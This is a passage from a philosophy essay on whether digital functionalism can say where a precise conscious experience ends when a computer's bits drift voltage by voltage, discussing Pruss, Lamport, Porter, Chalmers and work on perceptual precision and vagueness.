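Lamport generalises the point as Buridan's Principle, named after the donkey in a philosophers' tale that starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to choose either. According to the principle, no device can make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs within a bounded time. Lamport argues from the donkey's position, and the same steps work for a stored bit. Let *V*ₜ(*x*) be the voltage of a memory cell at time *t* if it started at *x* volts. A cell that starts at a firm 0 or a firm 1 stays there, so

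*V*ₜ(0) = 0 and *V*ₜ(3.3) = 3.3.

Physical systems of this kind change continuously with their starting conditions. If *V*ₜ(*x*) is continuous in *x*, it takes every value between 0 and 3.3 as *x* runs from one end of its range to the other. So for any deadline *t*, some starting voltages leave the cell in the undefined band at that time.

Adding a third outcome, so that the circuit signals a fault whenever it can't settle on 0 or 1, doesn't get round the principle. Lamport replies that the circuit would then have to detect whether it had settled, which raises the same difficulty. Adding a category of borderline heaps fails to solve the sorites for a similar reason. Noise doesn't help either, because although it makes a circuit nearly impossible to balance on purpose, it can push the circuit towards the balance point as easily as away from it.

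Lamport also considers a quantum device that reads a bit by sending an electron past a magnet, which deflects it up or down according to its spin. The device can fail to produce a result, even though a measurement of spin has only two possible results. For the device to produce a result by a deadline, the electron has to start within a limited region. The uncertainty principle then gives the electron some chance of moving so fast that the magnet hardly deflects it, and it flies between the two detectors.

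Engineers can make these failures very rare. The chance that a circuit is still hovering between 0 and 1 falls exponentially with time, so they place a second storage element after the first and wait a clock cycle before using the result. MIT OpenCourseWare estimates that a system might fail every few hours without this precaution and only once in years or decades with it. According to Lamport, a computer normally examines its own stored bits only once they have settled, and the failures come mainly from signals that arrive from outside. In normal operation, a computer's stored bits are never read at in-between voltages, and a digital functionalist might raise this as an objection, but Pruss's sequence takes a stored bit through the undefined band one electron at a time.

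Buridan's Principle is about how long a decision takes, and it doesn't show that it is ever vague which bit a circuit stores. A hovering circuit still has a particular voltage at each moment. The principle also doesn't strictly apply to the removal sequence, because electrons come in whole numbers. The starting voltages in the example are 0.16 millivolts apart, so perhaps none falls exactly on the balance point, though the nearest is at most 0.08 millivolts away. In the standard model, a small distance from balance grows exponentially, so growing from 0.08 millivolts to one volt would take only about four times as long as growing from 0.1 volts to one volt.

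In a simplified model without noise, one removal would therefore separate the machines whose bit eventually settles to 0 from those whose bit settles to 1. This boundary would be exact, but it concerns the machines' later behavior. At the start, the two machines on either side of it differ by a single electron, and under the specification, neither of their voltages has a logical value.

For a single bit, the physics supports much of Pruss's description. Removing thousands of electrons leaves the logical value unchanged, but further removals bring the voltage into a range where the hardware doesn't determine exactly where the 0 ends. Several exact voltages could serve as the endpoint, such as one gate's switching point or the loop's balance point, but these may differ. We would expect this if implementation has borderline cases, though an epistemicist could still hold that the 0 ends at one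 of these voltages or at some other exact voltage.

### Other atoms and spare copies

Most of a computer's atoms, such as those in the casing and the spare silicon, affect its bits much less directly than the charge on its wires does. Removing an electron from a transistor's input wire only moves the voltage along the transistor's transfer curve, whereas removing an atom from the transistor may shift the curve itself, though the shifted curve is still continuous. Some of a transistor's atoms could matter a good deal, because in the smallest transistors that Shivakumar and colleagues modelled, an insulating layer is 0.8 nanometres thick, which is only a few atoms.

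Computers also protect their bits against accidental flips. Shivakumar and colleagues note that most processors of their time protected their caches with parity checks or error-correcting codes. A parity check adds a bit that records whether the number of 1s in a group is odd or even, which reveals a single flip but not where it happened. An error-correcting code adds enough extra bits to find the flip and reverse it. The simplest one stores every bit three times and uses the value that most of the copies share.

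Suppose the bit in the example has three copies, all starting at 0 volts. Removing electrons from the first copy doesn't affect the vote, because the other two determine the result whatever the first one's voltage is, even if it is in the undefined band. After about 20,600 removals, the first copy reaches 3.3 volts and is a firm 1. This changes the computational state if that state includes the separate copies, but not if it includes only the result of the vote. A functionalist who wants *M* to survive would choose the second definition. The first and third copies now differ, so the second determines the result, and it can lose 5,000 electrons before it leaves the low band.

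The corrected bit is therefore safely 0 for about 25,600 removals, roughly five times as many as without the copies. After that, the second copy enters the undefined band, and the output of the voting circuit, whose gates have continuous transfer curves, depends on an in-between voltage. A more powerful code would delay this by correcting more flips, but once it reaches its limit, the next bit to drift into the undefined band raises the same problem.

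## Whether the machine's behaviour can fix the boundary

Digital functionalists can look for the end of *M* in what the machine does with the voltage rather than in the voltage itself. IanS, a commenter under Pruss's post, made this reply and revised it when Pruss objected.

IanS starts from the formal description of a digital computer: a large but finite number of states, rules for moving from one state to the next, and rules for interacting with the environment. If a computer has experiences, it has them because of these states and rules, and the hardware either follows the rules or doesn't. He thinks the point of a digital machine is that we can ignore its voltages as long as it works properly. So *M* ends when the computer "fails in the ordinary sense". This happens when a voltage has drifted so far that the next logic gate gives the wrong output, or the machine is in the wrong state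 at the next clock cycle, the regular tick on which a processor changes state.

This proposal is consistent with Pruss's judgement that *M* can survive at 0.9 volts, since the next gate still responds to the bit as a 0. It also explains why one removal matters when thousands before it did not, since that removal makes the machine go wrong. IanS adds that a computer might still be conscious after a few errors, though differently, and any difference is enough to end *M*.

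### Errors that haven't happened yet

Pruss first objects that IanS's rule makes an experience depend on the future. Suppose *M* lasts from clock cycle *n* to cycle *n* + *k*, and something annihilates the computer straight afterwards. The computer's state at *n* + *k* is correct, but at *n* + *k* + 1 it no longer exists, so it isn't in the right state then. By the rule, it was therefore not in *M* at *n* + *k*, although it would have been if it had not been annihilated.

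Functionalists can avoid this result by treating *M* as a process. Between cycle *n* and cycle *n* + *k* the machine makes *k* transitions, and it can make them all correctly before anything destroys it. But the last state still has to be the right one, and if it includes a bit at 1.4 volts, we need to know whether that bit is a 0.

Functionalists could instead call the machine's state faulty if it would lead to an error, supposing the computer carried on as before. Pruss replies that quantum physics probably leaves no fact about what the machine would do, only a probability that it would go wrong. (He makes an exception for Molinism, the view that God knows what each person would freely choose in any situation, because someone could take a similar view of electrons.) Functionalists would then have to say how probable an error must be before it disqualifies the present state.

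That probability also changes gradually. Suppose the next gate switches at 1.4 volts, the noise on the wire has a standard deviation of 10 millivolts, and each electron removed raises the voltage by 0.16 millivolts, as in the earlier example. The chance that the gate misreads the 0 then rises from 0.1 per cent to 99.9 per cent over about 390 removals, and no single removal adds more than about 0.6 of a percentage point.

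If the line is drawn at "more likely than not", it isn't clear whether that applies to each bit or to the whole machine. If *M* depends on a million bits, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an error, each bit is almost certain to be right, but the chance of at least one error is about 63 per cent. The machine would then be in *M* under a rule for single bits but not under a rule for the whole machine.

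William, another commenter, compares the end of *M* to freezing. In repeated experiments, a liquid that nominally freezes at 0 °C may freeze anywhere between 0.1 and −1.3 °C, and freezing becomes more likely as the temperature falls. *M* might also end at different points on different occasions. Pruss answers that the physical state determines whether *M* occurs, so chance can't. Digital functionalists have to agree, because if experience depends on the computational state, and the computational state on the physical state, two machines in exactly the same physical state can't differ in whether they are in *M*. Chance can only affect which physical state comes next.

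Pruss also points out that "wrong" needs its own boundary. The state at the next cycle is another set of voltages, so we have to ask how far out of range they must be to count as wrong. He thinks IanS has only moved the problem to a later cycle.

Moving it does make it smaller, however. In a chain of gates, each with a gain of 10 in the middle of its range and an undefined band 1.2 volts wide, the first gate's output stays inside the band for about 750 successive removals. The number falls to about 75 for the second gate, seven or eight for the third, and less than one for the fourth. Without noise, the fourth gate's output might therefore be a firm 0 or a firm 1 at every step of the removal sequence, and there would be a clear answer to whether it was wrong.

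This is probably the best version of IanS's first proposal, but it brings back the dependence on later events, since the fourth gate responds after the first. It also works only if there is no noise, and 10 millivolts of noise is more than sixty times the effect of one electron. If the stored bit feeds several chains with different switching points, each chain gives a clear result, but the results may conflict.

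### A different computer

IanS accepted these points and tried again. He now said that once someone starts altering the voltages, the machine is no longer the original computer. After a small alteration it is still *formally* the same, meaning that we can redraw the voltage ranges so that it has the same states as before, each causing the next in the same way. If the original was in some phenomenal state, the altered machine is in the corresponding one. After a large alteration, we can't redraw the ranges this way. The result may be a formally different digital computer or a hybrid of digital and analog, and we can't be sure that its experiences match the original's.

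If the voltage ranges are redrawn, the datasheet no longer determines which voltages count as 0 or 1. A bit at 0.9 volts is a 0 if the low range extends to 1 volt. IanS thinks that even swapping the two ranges, so that high voltages stand for 0 and low ones for 1, would not change a computer's experiences.

Not all functionalists would grant this. In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, Pruss allows that a functionalist may deny that formally identical systems must have the same qualia, the felt qualities of experience. On some accounts, a quale depends partly on how a system implements its basic components. Digital functionalists can't say this, because they hold that two systems in the same computational state must have the same qualia.

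IanS himself noticed the difficulty that two formally different computers might still share some experiences, because the differences between them might be irrelevant to those experiences, just as much of what happens in a brain never reaches consciousness. He asked on what basis we would match them. Pruss answered that there is always a sharp fact about whether two entities are in exactly the same phenomenal state, and that he suspected this was a problem for physicalism. IanS, who is partially red-green colourblind, wondered what it would mean for his red to be exactly the same as other people's. Pruss replied that there is a fact about it even when we can't discover it.

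Pruss didn't address the claim that the altered machine is a different computer, but his argument doesn't require it to be the same one. Each physical state in the removal sequence can belong to a new machine. One of these machines is still the last that is formally the same as the first, and we can ask what makes it the last. IanS's definition requires each state to follow causally from the one before, so we again have to ask how often a gate may fail before it no longer counts as causing the right state.

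### Bits in orbit

Mitchell Porter raised a similar problem, apparently some years before Pruss, in a discussion under his post *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology* on the forum LessWrong. He called it the sorites problem for functionalist theories of qualia. He objected that functionalists define mental states by large-scale quantities, such as how many neurons are firing, and that making these definitions exact requires one arbitrary cut-off after another. Perhaps 4,000 active colour neurons give one shade of red and 4,001 give another. A cell might then need ten receptors of the right type, not nine, to count as a colour neuron, and it might count as firing only if its signal travels the whole length of its fibre.

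Another participant suggested that having a certain experience might be an objective structural property of a physical system. In a universe of Newtonian particles, for instance, the distances between particles have exact ratios, whatever anyone thinks about them. Porter replied by imagining a computer built in that universe.

Each bit is a heavy body with or without a medium-sized mass orbiting it at a standard distance. To read the bit, the computer sends a very light probe past the heavy body. If the orbit is occupied, the probe swings round and returns the way it came, and the bit is a 1. If the orbit is empty, the probe goes straight through, and the bit is a 0. Adding a mass to the orbit or knocking one out rewrites the bit.

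A probe that turns through 90 degrees hasn't returned to its sender, but one that turns through 179.999999 degrees has come close enough for any reasonably robust machine. Somewhere between those angles, a 1 gives way to a 0. Porter argues that we can pick an exact angle, but that nothing about how the machine works singles it out. The probe's return matters only if it causes the right change in the next part of the machine. Whether it does depends on the angle and on how the masses there are arranged, which can also vary continuously. Some arrangements would catch a returning probe over a wide range of angles and others only over a narrow one.

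Pruss's objection about the next clock cycle has the same structure. In both cases the proposal uses a later event to classify a present state, but the later event needs classifying too. Porter's example also shows that exact physics doesn't prevent this. Every distance and angle in his universe has a definite value, but it is still unclear where the 1s end.

Porter doesn't think a vague boundary between 0 and 1 matters for ordinary computers. Suppose a transistor reliably does one thing with no extra electrons and another with 1,000. If it has 569, there may be no answer to whether it holds a 0 or a 1, but engineers don't need one because they make sure such in-between states hardly ever occur. He thinks consciousness is different because it exists whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe a system as conscious. A theory of consciousness therefore has to cover every possible physical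 state, including those no working machine enters. He concluded that the physical basis of experience must be exact at the smallest scale, and speculated that it might involve quantum entanglement in the brain.

### Islands of working states

Porter's opponent replied that Porter had misunderstood what it means to treat a physical system as a computer. The opponent said that we assign computational states only to the physical states the system occupies when it works, not to every state it could be in, and that those working states stay well apart from one another.

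Let *W* be the set of these working states. Write *T*(*s*) for the physical state that follows *s* one clock cycle later, and *δ* for the program's rule, which takes each computational state to the next. (The inputs are left out for simplicity.) The function *g* from physical to computational states has to meet three conditions:

- *g* gives a computational state for every *s* in *W*, and for nothing outside *W*.
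- If *s* is in *W*, then *T*(*s*) is in *W*.
- If *s* is in *W*, then *g*(*T*(*s*)) = *δ*(*g*(*s*)).

The last condition means that the machine's physical changes match the program's steps. Take a circuit that flips one bit every cycle. If it is at 0.4 volts, *g* gives 0, and the program's rule turns 0 into 1. If we instead let the circuit run for one cycle, it goes to, say, 3.2 volts, and *g* gives the same result, 1.

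Porter's opponent adds that *W* should consist of "isolated islands" with broad channels between them. For a stored bit, the low and high bands are islands and the undefined band is a channel. A system we can properly treat as a computer never enters the channels, so it is never in a vague computational state.

This describes ordinary computers well, but the second condition holds only while a machine is running undisturbed. A machine on an island won't drift off by itself, but someone could still remove 6,000 electrons and leave a bit at 0.96 volts.

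Porter's opponent considered a case in which cosmic rays knock a brain into a random state in one of the channels. He said most such states would be inert mush with no experience, but some would have experiences. He conceded that if this happened regularly, it would be wrong to treat the brain as a computer, except perhaps as one in which a single microscopic change could sometimes change the experience. Since it doesn't happen, he saw no need to worry.

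This concession is awkward for digital functionalists. If some states in the channels have experiences, those experiences don't depend on computational states, because *g* assigns no computational states to the channels. If no state in the channels has an experience, *M* ends at the edge of its island, and the three conditions don't determine where that edge is. For example, a memory cell meets them whether its low island runs from 0 to 0.8 volts or from 0 to 0.7, since the cell pulls any voltage in either range down towards 0.

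In a noiseless memory cell, choosing the widest islands that meet the conditions means they are no longer isolated. The island for 0 then includes every voltage below the balance point, because the cell eventually settles to 0 from all of them, and the channel between the islands shrinks to a single voltage. The gates that read the cell also behave unpredictably near the balance point, so the machine as a whole may go wrong well before the cell does.

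Removing atoms can also destroy the islands instead of pushing the machine off them. A memory cell has two stable states only if a small disturbance grows as it travels around the loop of inverters. If the transistors lose enough atoms, the loop's gain drops to 1 and the two stable states merge. In a noiseless model this happens at an exact gain, and that threshold isn't arbitrary, because a cell with one stable state can't store a bit.

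But the cell becomes useless long before its loop gain falls to 1. In a simple model of a 3.3-volt cell, a gain of 1.01 leaves the stable voltages about 280 millivolts on either side of the balance point. At a gain of 1.0001 they are 29 millivolts from it, and noise of 10 millivolts would keep flipping the bit. So a functionalist who puts the boundary at a gain of exactly 1 has to say that *M* can depend on a bit that the machine can't keep. If they put it at a higher gain, they have to say how well the cell must keep its bit.

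### Right answers by luck

In two earlier posts, Pruss argued that the question of how well the parts must work arises even when nothing goes wrong. In *Conscious computers and reliability*, Pruss (2018) imagines a company that makes a conscious and perfectly reliable computer, C₀. Another firm copies it with slightly less reliable components to make C₁. A third makes a still less reliable C₂, and so on to C₁₀₀₀₀, whose components give completely random outputs. One day, all 10,001 machines receive the same inputs, and by chance every component in every machine does exactly what its counterpart in C₀ does.

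C₁₀₀₀₀ isn't computing anything. Pruss compares its outputs to a copy of *Hamlet* typed by monkeys, which has no intelligent author. If consciousness requires computation, C₁₀₀₀₀ isn't conscious. But C₁ is, because if consciousness required perfect reliability, we wouldn't be conscious. So consciousness disappears somewhere between C₁ and C₁₀₀₀₀, although all the machines do the same things. Pruss thinks consciousness isn't vague, so he concludes there must be an exact level of reliability at which it is lost. He accepts that this would be no problem for functionalism if the dividing line were natural, but he doubts that anyone can specify such a line.

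Pruss (2019), in *Functionalism and imperfect reliability*, replaces the row of machines with a knob on each logic gate. A gate set to *p* gives the right output with probability *p* in each clock cycle, independently of the other gates. At 1 the gate is always right, at 0 it always gives the opposite output, and at 0.5 it gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever its inputs. Call the whole computer C*ₚ* when every knob is at *p*. C₁ thinks, and C₀.₅ doesn't, even if its outputs happen to match those of C₁. An and-gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and a nand-gate always gives the opposite output. A part that gives random outputs regardless of its inputs is no more an and-gate than a nand-gate.

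The matching run is extremely unlikely, because the chance that all *N* of the computer's gate operations come out right is *pᴺ*.

| Gate reliability *p* | Chance that 100 operations all succeed | Chance that 10,000 operations all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.00005 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵⁸ |
| 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 5 × 10⁻³⁰¹¹ |

Nobody will ever see C₀.₅ match C₁ for a day, but such a run is possible, and digital functionalism is a claim about every possible machine. A functionalist might object, with some force, that we shouldn't trust our judgements about such improbable cases. But we judge less extreme luck without difficulty. For example, a commenter on the 2018 post remarks that someone who guesses on a three-question true-or-false test has a one in eight chance of full marks, so the right answers don't prove that the person knew anything.

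The lucky machines are a problem for IanS's first proposal. If *M* ends when the computer makes an error, it never ends in C₀.₅, because C₀.₅ makes no errors on the day in question. IanS could accept that a machine with random gates is in *M* as long as it happens to make no errors. That would remove the boundary between C₁ and C₀.₅, but experience would then depend on the pattern of outputs and not on whether the inputs affect them. Few functionalists want to say that, because they define mental states by their causes and effects.

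Otherwise they need a minimum level of reliability. Suppose they require the whole run to be more likely than not to succeed. For a run of 100 operations, *p* must be above about 0.993, and for 10,000 operations, above about 0.99993. A computer with *p* = 0.999 could then have a short pain but not a long one, even if every operation succeeded in both cases.

A more natural line comes from the way machines correct errors, in a design that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Suppose a computer keeps three independent copies of each bit and repeatedly replaces them with the result of a majority vote, and suppose that the voting gates are themselves right only with probability *p*. Let each copy be right with probability ½ + *d*, where *d* is a small advantage over guessing. The majority is then right with probability of about ½ + 1.5*d*. Passing the result through an unreliable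 voting gate multiplies the advantage by 2*p* − 1, so after one round it is about

1.5(2*p* − 1)*d*.

The advantage grows when 1.5(2*p* − 1) is greater than 1, that is, when *p* is greater than 5/6. The machine can then retain some information about the bit indefinitely. If *p* is below 5/6, each round of voting brings the copies closer to random, and the machine gradually loses the bit.

Functionalists could say that a machine stops computing at this point because it can no longer preserve its own states. Nobody chose the limit of 5/6 for a datasheet, but it does depend on the design, and with five copies instead of three it is about 0.77. A machine just above the limit also barely works as a computer, like the memory cell whose gain is only just above 1. At *p* = 0.84, for example, the copies settle at being right only about 62 per cent of the time. The machine in Pruss's example has ordinary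 gates with no voting, so the limit doesn't apply to it.

For ordinary gates, 0.5 might be the natural boundary, because at any higher setting a gate's output is some guide to what the output should be. If C*ₚ* computes whenever *p* exceeds 0.5, the boundary isn't arbitrary. Pruss finds it very plausible that a machine with *p* very close to 0.5 still has no thoughts, and most people would probably agree. But this is a judgement about an extreme case, and a functionalist who rejects it doesn't have to choose a number such as 0.87 as the boundary.

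A commenter whom Pruss calls Heath draws a more general lesson from the 2019 argument. He thinks that whatever makes a state conscious must be *occurrent*, or actually present at the time. But whether a mechanism computes something depends on what it is likely to do, or would do in other circumstances. If he is right, computation is the wrong sort of property to explain experience, and no choice of reliability level will help. Functionalists would answer that nobody has shown that conscious states are occurrent in this sense. On their view, what makes a state a pain includes what it tends to cause, even if it doesn't have those effects on a given occasion.

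### Less of the same experience

In the 2019 post, Pruss also argues that the experience couldn't fade out gradually. People who wake up slowly have increasingly intense experiences. But intensity is part of what an experience is like, so on a computational theory it depends on what the machine computes. Each C*ₚ* computes either the same thing as C₁ or nothing relevant. As the knobs turn up from 0.5, the machine would therefore jump from no experience to one of full intensity, which he finds implausible. One commenter replies that nature contains many sudden transitions and that consciousness might be another.

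The philosopher Nick Bostrom's view avoids the jump by separating the quality of an experience from its quantity. Two computers that run the same conscious program produce two experiences of exactly the same kind, which he regards as twice as much experience, although neither is more intense. He argues that a computer with unreliable parts can produce a fraction of an experience. So as the knobs turn down, what it is like to be C*ₚ* could stay exactly the same while the amount of experience declined to nothing.

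In the comments on his 2018 post, Pruss writes that if consciousness declines continuously, there has to be a function from degrees of reliability to degrees of consciousness, and that the choice of function seems as arbitrary as the choice of a cut-off. Rival functions are easy to produce. The quantity of experience might be 2*p* − 1, the square of that, or the number of bits of information that a gate's output carries about the correct output when 0 and 1 are equally likely. All three give 0 at *p* = 0.5 and 1 at *p* = 1, but at *p* = 0.9 they give 0.8, 0.64 and about 0.53.

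An arbitrary-looking function is less damaging for *M* than an arbitrary cut-off would be, though. *M* is a matter of what the experience is like, and on Bostrom's view the quantity makes no difference to that, so a machine with half the usual quantity is still in *M*. All three functions put the end of *M* at *p* = 0.5, so a functionalist could say where *M* ends without knowing which function was right. But the functionalist would have to accept that there can be half an experience of blue that is no fainter, shorter or smaller than a whole one, and it is hard to know what that would mean for the machine that has it.

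### Which computation a machine carries out

The reliability arguments assume that C₁ has gates of definite kinds and computes something definite. Critics of computational theories often deny this, saying that computation is fuzzy or that it depends on the observer. These two objections need different answers.

*Are algorithms always arbitrary?* identifies three choices that someone has to make before a part of the physical world counts as implementing an algorithm: which set of causal relationships to separate from its surroundings, which inputs and outputs to attend to, and what the states of those inputs and outputs mean. People usually regard all three choices as arbitrary unless an outside observer settles them. The paper holds that some computational theories of mind can survive some of the challenges these choices raise.

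Which function a gate computes depends on the meanings we assign to its signals. A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high is an and-gate if high stands for 1. If high stands for 0, the same hardware is an or-gate, because its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. IanS's remark about swapped logic levels suggests an answer. If someone swaps the labels throughout the machine, each state still leads to the same next state under its new name. A functionalist who thinks that experience depends only on this causal pattern doesn't need to know which labels are correct.

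David Chalmers takes this approach. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* he defends the principle that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. The principle needs an account of when a physical system has a given organisation. Without one, critics can claim that a wall or a rock implements any program. They can list the rock's physical states over the next minute, list the states the program would go through, and pair them in order.

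Chalmers's conditions for implementation rule this out. The physical states have to match every transition in the program, including those that would have occurred with other inputs, rather than just one run, and each state has to reliably cause the next. He also requires separate parts of the computational state, such as individual bits, to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. The rock fails because its states would not have changed accordingly if the program had received a different input. C₀.₅ fails for the same reason, even if its outputs match C₁'s on a particular day.

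These conditions go a long way towards showing that implementation doesn't depend on an observer, but they do less to remove fuzziness. "Reliably" is vague, and Pruss's knobs raise a problem for exactly that word. We must also group voltages into 0s and 1s before we can check whether the transitions match, and several groupings may pass.

This fuzziness is harmless for most purposes. Engineers know that a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two bits, performs addition, even if they can't say exactly how badly it must malfunction before it stops adding. Porter's transistor with 569 electrons is the same kind of case. A computational theory of addition doesn't need an exact boundary, so fuzziness alone is no reason to think that a circuit's computation is unreal or invented by observers. Digital functionalism about *M* needs an exact boundary only if the precision premise is true.

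### What a part is supposed to do

Robert Koons and Pruss propose that functional states depend instead on proper function, which is what a part is supposed to do rather than what it actually does or would do. A heart that beats badly or stops is still a heart, and its function is still to pump blood.

The proposal deals with a weakness in accounts that rely on what a machine would do in other circumstances. Suppose someone attaches a monitor to every gate in a conscious computer. The monitor has a script of the outputs the gates will produce that day, and it would force the scripted output if a gate ever departed from the script. Every gate follows the script, so the monitor does nothing. But with the monitor attached, the gates would not have given different outputs if their inputs had been different, so by Chalmers's conditions the computer may have stopped implementing its program. It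 is hard to believe that a monitor that never acts could end an experience. If proper function is what matters, the monitor makes no difference, because the gates are still supposed to respond to their inputs.

Proper function would also change what we say about C₀.₅. Pruss argued that a gate with random outputs is no more an and-gate than a nand-gate. But if its purpose makes it an and-gate, then it is a very bad and-gate, just as a blind eye is still an eye, and it would remain one however unreliable it became. A functionalist would still have to decide whether a machine full of broken and-gates that happen to give the right outputs is thinking, because a part can have a function without performing it.

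Proper function doesn't remove the boundary from the removal sequence either. A transistor can lose some of its atoms and keep its purpose, but the last remaining atom isn't a transistor, even a broken one. Another difficulty is that a logic gate seems to get its function from its designers, whereas a heart might get its function from natural selection or, as Aristotle thought, from the nature of the animal. The designers intended voltages up to 0.8 volts to count as low, and wrote that limit into the datasheet that Pruss dismissed as irrelevant to experience. If their intentions fix the machine's functional states, two computers with identical atoms and voltages could differ in whether they were in *M*, because one design team had 0.8 volts in mind and the other had 0.7.

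## Whether a maximally precise state can have borderline cases

Functionalists can avoid saying where *M* ends by denying that it has an exact end. On this view, as a bit drifts from 0 towards 1, the machine passes through states in which there is no definite fact about whether it is in *M*. Pruss mentions this as another solution to his puzzle in the discussion under his post, but it seems wrong to him. He thinks it can be vague whether two systems are in approximately the same phenomenal state, but never whether they are in exactly the same one.

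"Vague" can mean several things here. A word for a kind of experience can be loose, as "seeing blue" is. An experience can have unspecific content, presenting something only roughly, as blurred vision does. Or a property can have indeterminate instantiation, so that there is no definite fact about whether something has it, however exact the property is. Only indeterminate instantiation would let functionalists avoid the sharp boundary.

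### Loose words and blurred experiences

Pruss grants that it can be vague whether someone is seeing blue or purple, but the experience may still be of one exact shade. A more precise vocabulary would remove the vagueness without changing the experience. This kind of vagueness doesn't affect *M*, because *M* can be defined without colour words.

Blurred and peripheral vision look more promising, since the experience itself seems to lack detail. In *Modeling Mental Qualities*, Lee notes that a crimson object looks crimson when seen directly but just looks red at the edge of vision, where the experience leaves open which shade of red it is. Lee calls the peripheral experience less precise. In Pruss's sense, though, *M* is maximally precise because nothing about what it is like is left open, and a blurred experience can meet that standard. Lee likewise says that there is only one way to have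 the exact property that characterises a person's peripheral experience at a given moment, although that property represents no specific shade.

Lee also has a way to compare blurred experiences mathematically. The usual models treat each colour experience as a point in a space with dimensions such as hue and brightness. Lee uses regions instead, with larger regions for less precise experiences, and measures the qualitative difference between two experiences with regions *A* and *B* as

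qual(*A*, *B*) = [avg(*A*, *B*∖*A*) × μ(*B*∖*A*) + avg(*B*, *A*∖*B*) × μ(*A*∖*B*)] ÷ μ(*A* ∪ *B*).

Here μ is the size of a region, avg is the average distance between the points of two regions, and *B*∖*A* is the part of *B* that lies outside *A*. On a scale of hue alone, in arbitrary units, suppose *A* runs from 10 to 20, which is a fairly blurred experience, and *B* runs from 10 to 20 + *d*. The formula then gives a difference of exactly *d*/2. If the region widens by a thousandth of a unit, the difference is 0.0005, which is not zero, so it is a different experience.

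A blurred *M* could be the experience whose region runs from 10 to 20. A machine in that state can still lose atoms, and we can still ask which atom's loss ends that state. Real blur may have no exact region because it fades out at the edges, but then the fading is part of what the experience is like, and *M* includes it.

Lee mentions a more radical view, on which a peripheral experience can be red without being any particular shade of red. *M* remains even on this view, because "red, and nothing more specific than that" completely describes such an experience, and a machine that began to see scarlet would no longer fit that description.

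### Whether an experience is as unspecific as its content

Philosophers disagree about whether blur belongs to what an experience is like or only to what it represents. Representationalists think that how an experience represents the world determines what it is like, so an unspecific content should bring an equally unspecific experience. Block, in *The Puzzle of Perceptual Precision*, argues that the precision of an experience can differ from the precision of its content. He measures precision by the range of values that a perception attributes to something. Seeing a person as between 5 feet 8 and 5 feet 10 is more precise than seeing them as between 5 feet 6 and 6 feet. He distinguishes precision from vagueness, which concerns whether the ends of the range are fuzzy.

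His first example is four striped patches arranged around a cross. The top patch has a contrast of 30 per cent, the bottom one 15 per cent, and the left and right ones 10 per cent. (Contrast here is the difference between the luminances of the lightest and darkest parts, divided by their sum.) When people keep their eyes on the cross, the four patches look roughly equal in contrast, though this varies a good deal from person to person. When they look straight at the top patch and then at the right-hand one, the two look clearly different.

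A representationalist could explain this by saying that peripheral vision attributes a wider range of contrasts, so its content is less precise. But Block cites evidence that vision represents contrast about as precisely up to 30 degrees from the line of sight as at the centre. If so, the experience becomes less precise towards the edge of vision but its content does not, so the content can't be what makes the experience the way it is.

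*Against Block on Attention and Mental Paint* offers representationalists a reply to Block and holds that he gives too little support for the Phenomenal Precision Principle, one of the claims he relies on. In *Phenomenal Precision and Some Possible Pitfalls*, Fink (2015) asks what it could mean for an experience, as opposed to its content, to be more or less precise. He describes noticing a bad smell that might come from a forgotten cheese sandwich or from faulty wiring. People in this situation know very well how it smells without knowing what they are smelling. Block (2015) replies in *Solely Generic Phenomenology* and accepts that this is the part of his paper that most needs clarifying.

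Pruss's argument doesn't depend on which view is right, because neither implies that it could be vague whether a machine is in *M*. If experiences are as unspecific as their contents, *M* may be a blurry experience whose blurriness is exactly specified. If experiences are more specific than their contents, as the smell seems to be, unspecific content is even less of a problem for the argument.

### Exactly 70 kilograms

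Pruss argues that because *M* is specified in every respect, it can never be vague whether a system is in *M*. The same inference fails for mass.

Suppose a ten-microgram flake of skin hangs from Ann's elbow by a few cells. The atoms of her body have a mass of exactly 70 kg with the flake and 69.99999999 kg without it. It is indeterminate whether the flake is still part of her body, so it is also indeterminate whether her body has a mass of exactly 70 kg, even though no mass could be more specific than that. It is definite, though, that her mass is approximately 70 kg. Pruss expects the opposite pattern, in which approximate sameness can be vague but exact sameness can't.

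He could reply that the vagueness in this example comes from the words "Ann's body". Each collection of atoms has a definite mass, and something in the room, the collection that includes the flake, definitely weighs exactly 70 kg. It may likewise be unclear which atoms belong to a computer, but we could instead ask whether anything in the room is in *M*. Nothing in Ann's case suggests that this question could lack a definite answer.

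Functionalists therefore need vagueness in what it takes to be in *M*, and not just in what counts as the machine. For a closer comparison, suppose a village has one club, with 39 paid-up members and one person who has filled in the form but not yet paid. If the rules don't cover this case, it is unsettled whether the club has exactly 40 members. The number 40 is exact, so the vagueness lies in membership, and it remains if we ask whether *anything* in the village is a club with exactly 40 members. Functionalists can say that *M* is exact, like the number, and that implementation is vague, like membership.

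### When implementation is vague

Write Δ for "definitely" and ∇ for "it is vague whether". Perkins, in *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception*, proves a principle that supports the earlier claim that vagueness about a circuit's bit would make it vague whether the machine is in *M*. For any two statements φ and ψ,

if Δ(φ if and only if ψ), then ∇φ if and only if ∇ψ.

If two statements are definitely equivalent, then one is vague exactly when the other is. Let *C* cover every computational state that gives rise to *M*. A digital functionalist thinks that a machine is in *M* if and only if it implements *C*. If that is definite, any machine that is a borderline case of implementing *C* is also a borderline case of being in *M*.

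The principle can also take us the other way, from the precision of experience to the precision of whatever it depends on. Perkins and Bayne use reasoning of this kind against representationalists. They imagine a woman called Avril looking at a dark red canvas, and then a long series of possible situations in which the canvas is very slightly more orange each time, while her perception of it stays exactly the same. At the start she perceives the canvas accurately, and by the end, when it is bright orange, she doesn't. In the middle it is vague whether she does. (In another version the canvas moves by a thousandth of a millimetre at a time until it is a metre away, which takes a million steps.)

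They explain the middle cases with what they call precise supervaluationism. On this theory, every property is precise, and vagueness arises when it is unsettled which property a word or a perception picks out. "Small number" might stand for "less than 19", "less than 20" or "less than 21", each of which has an exact limit. Similarly, Avril's perception attributes some range of colours to the canvas, but no particular range is definitely the one it attributes.

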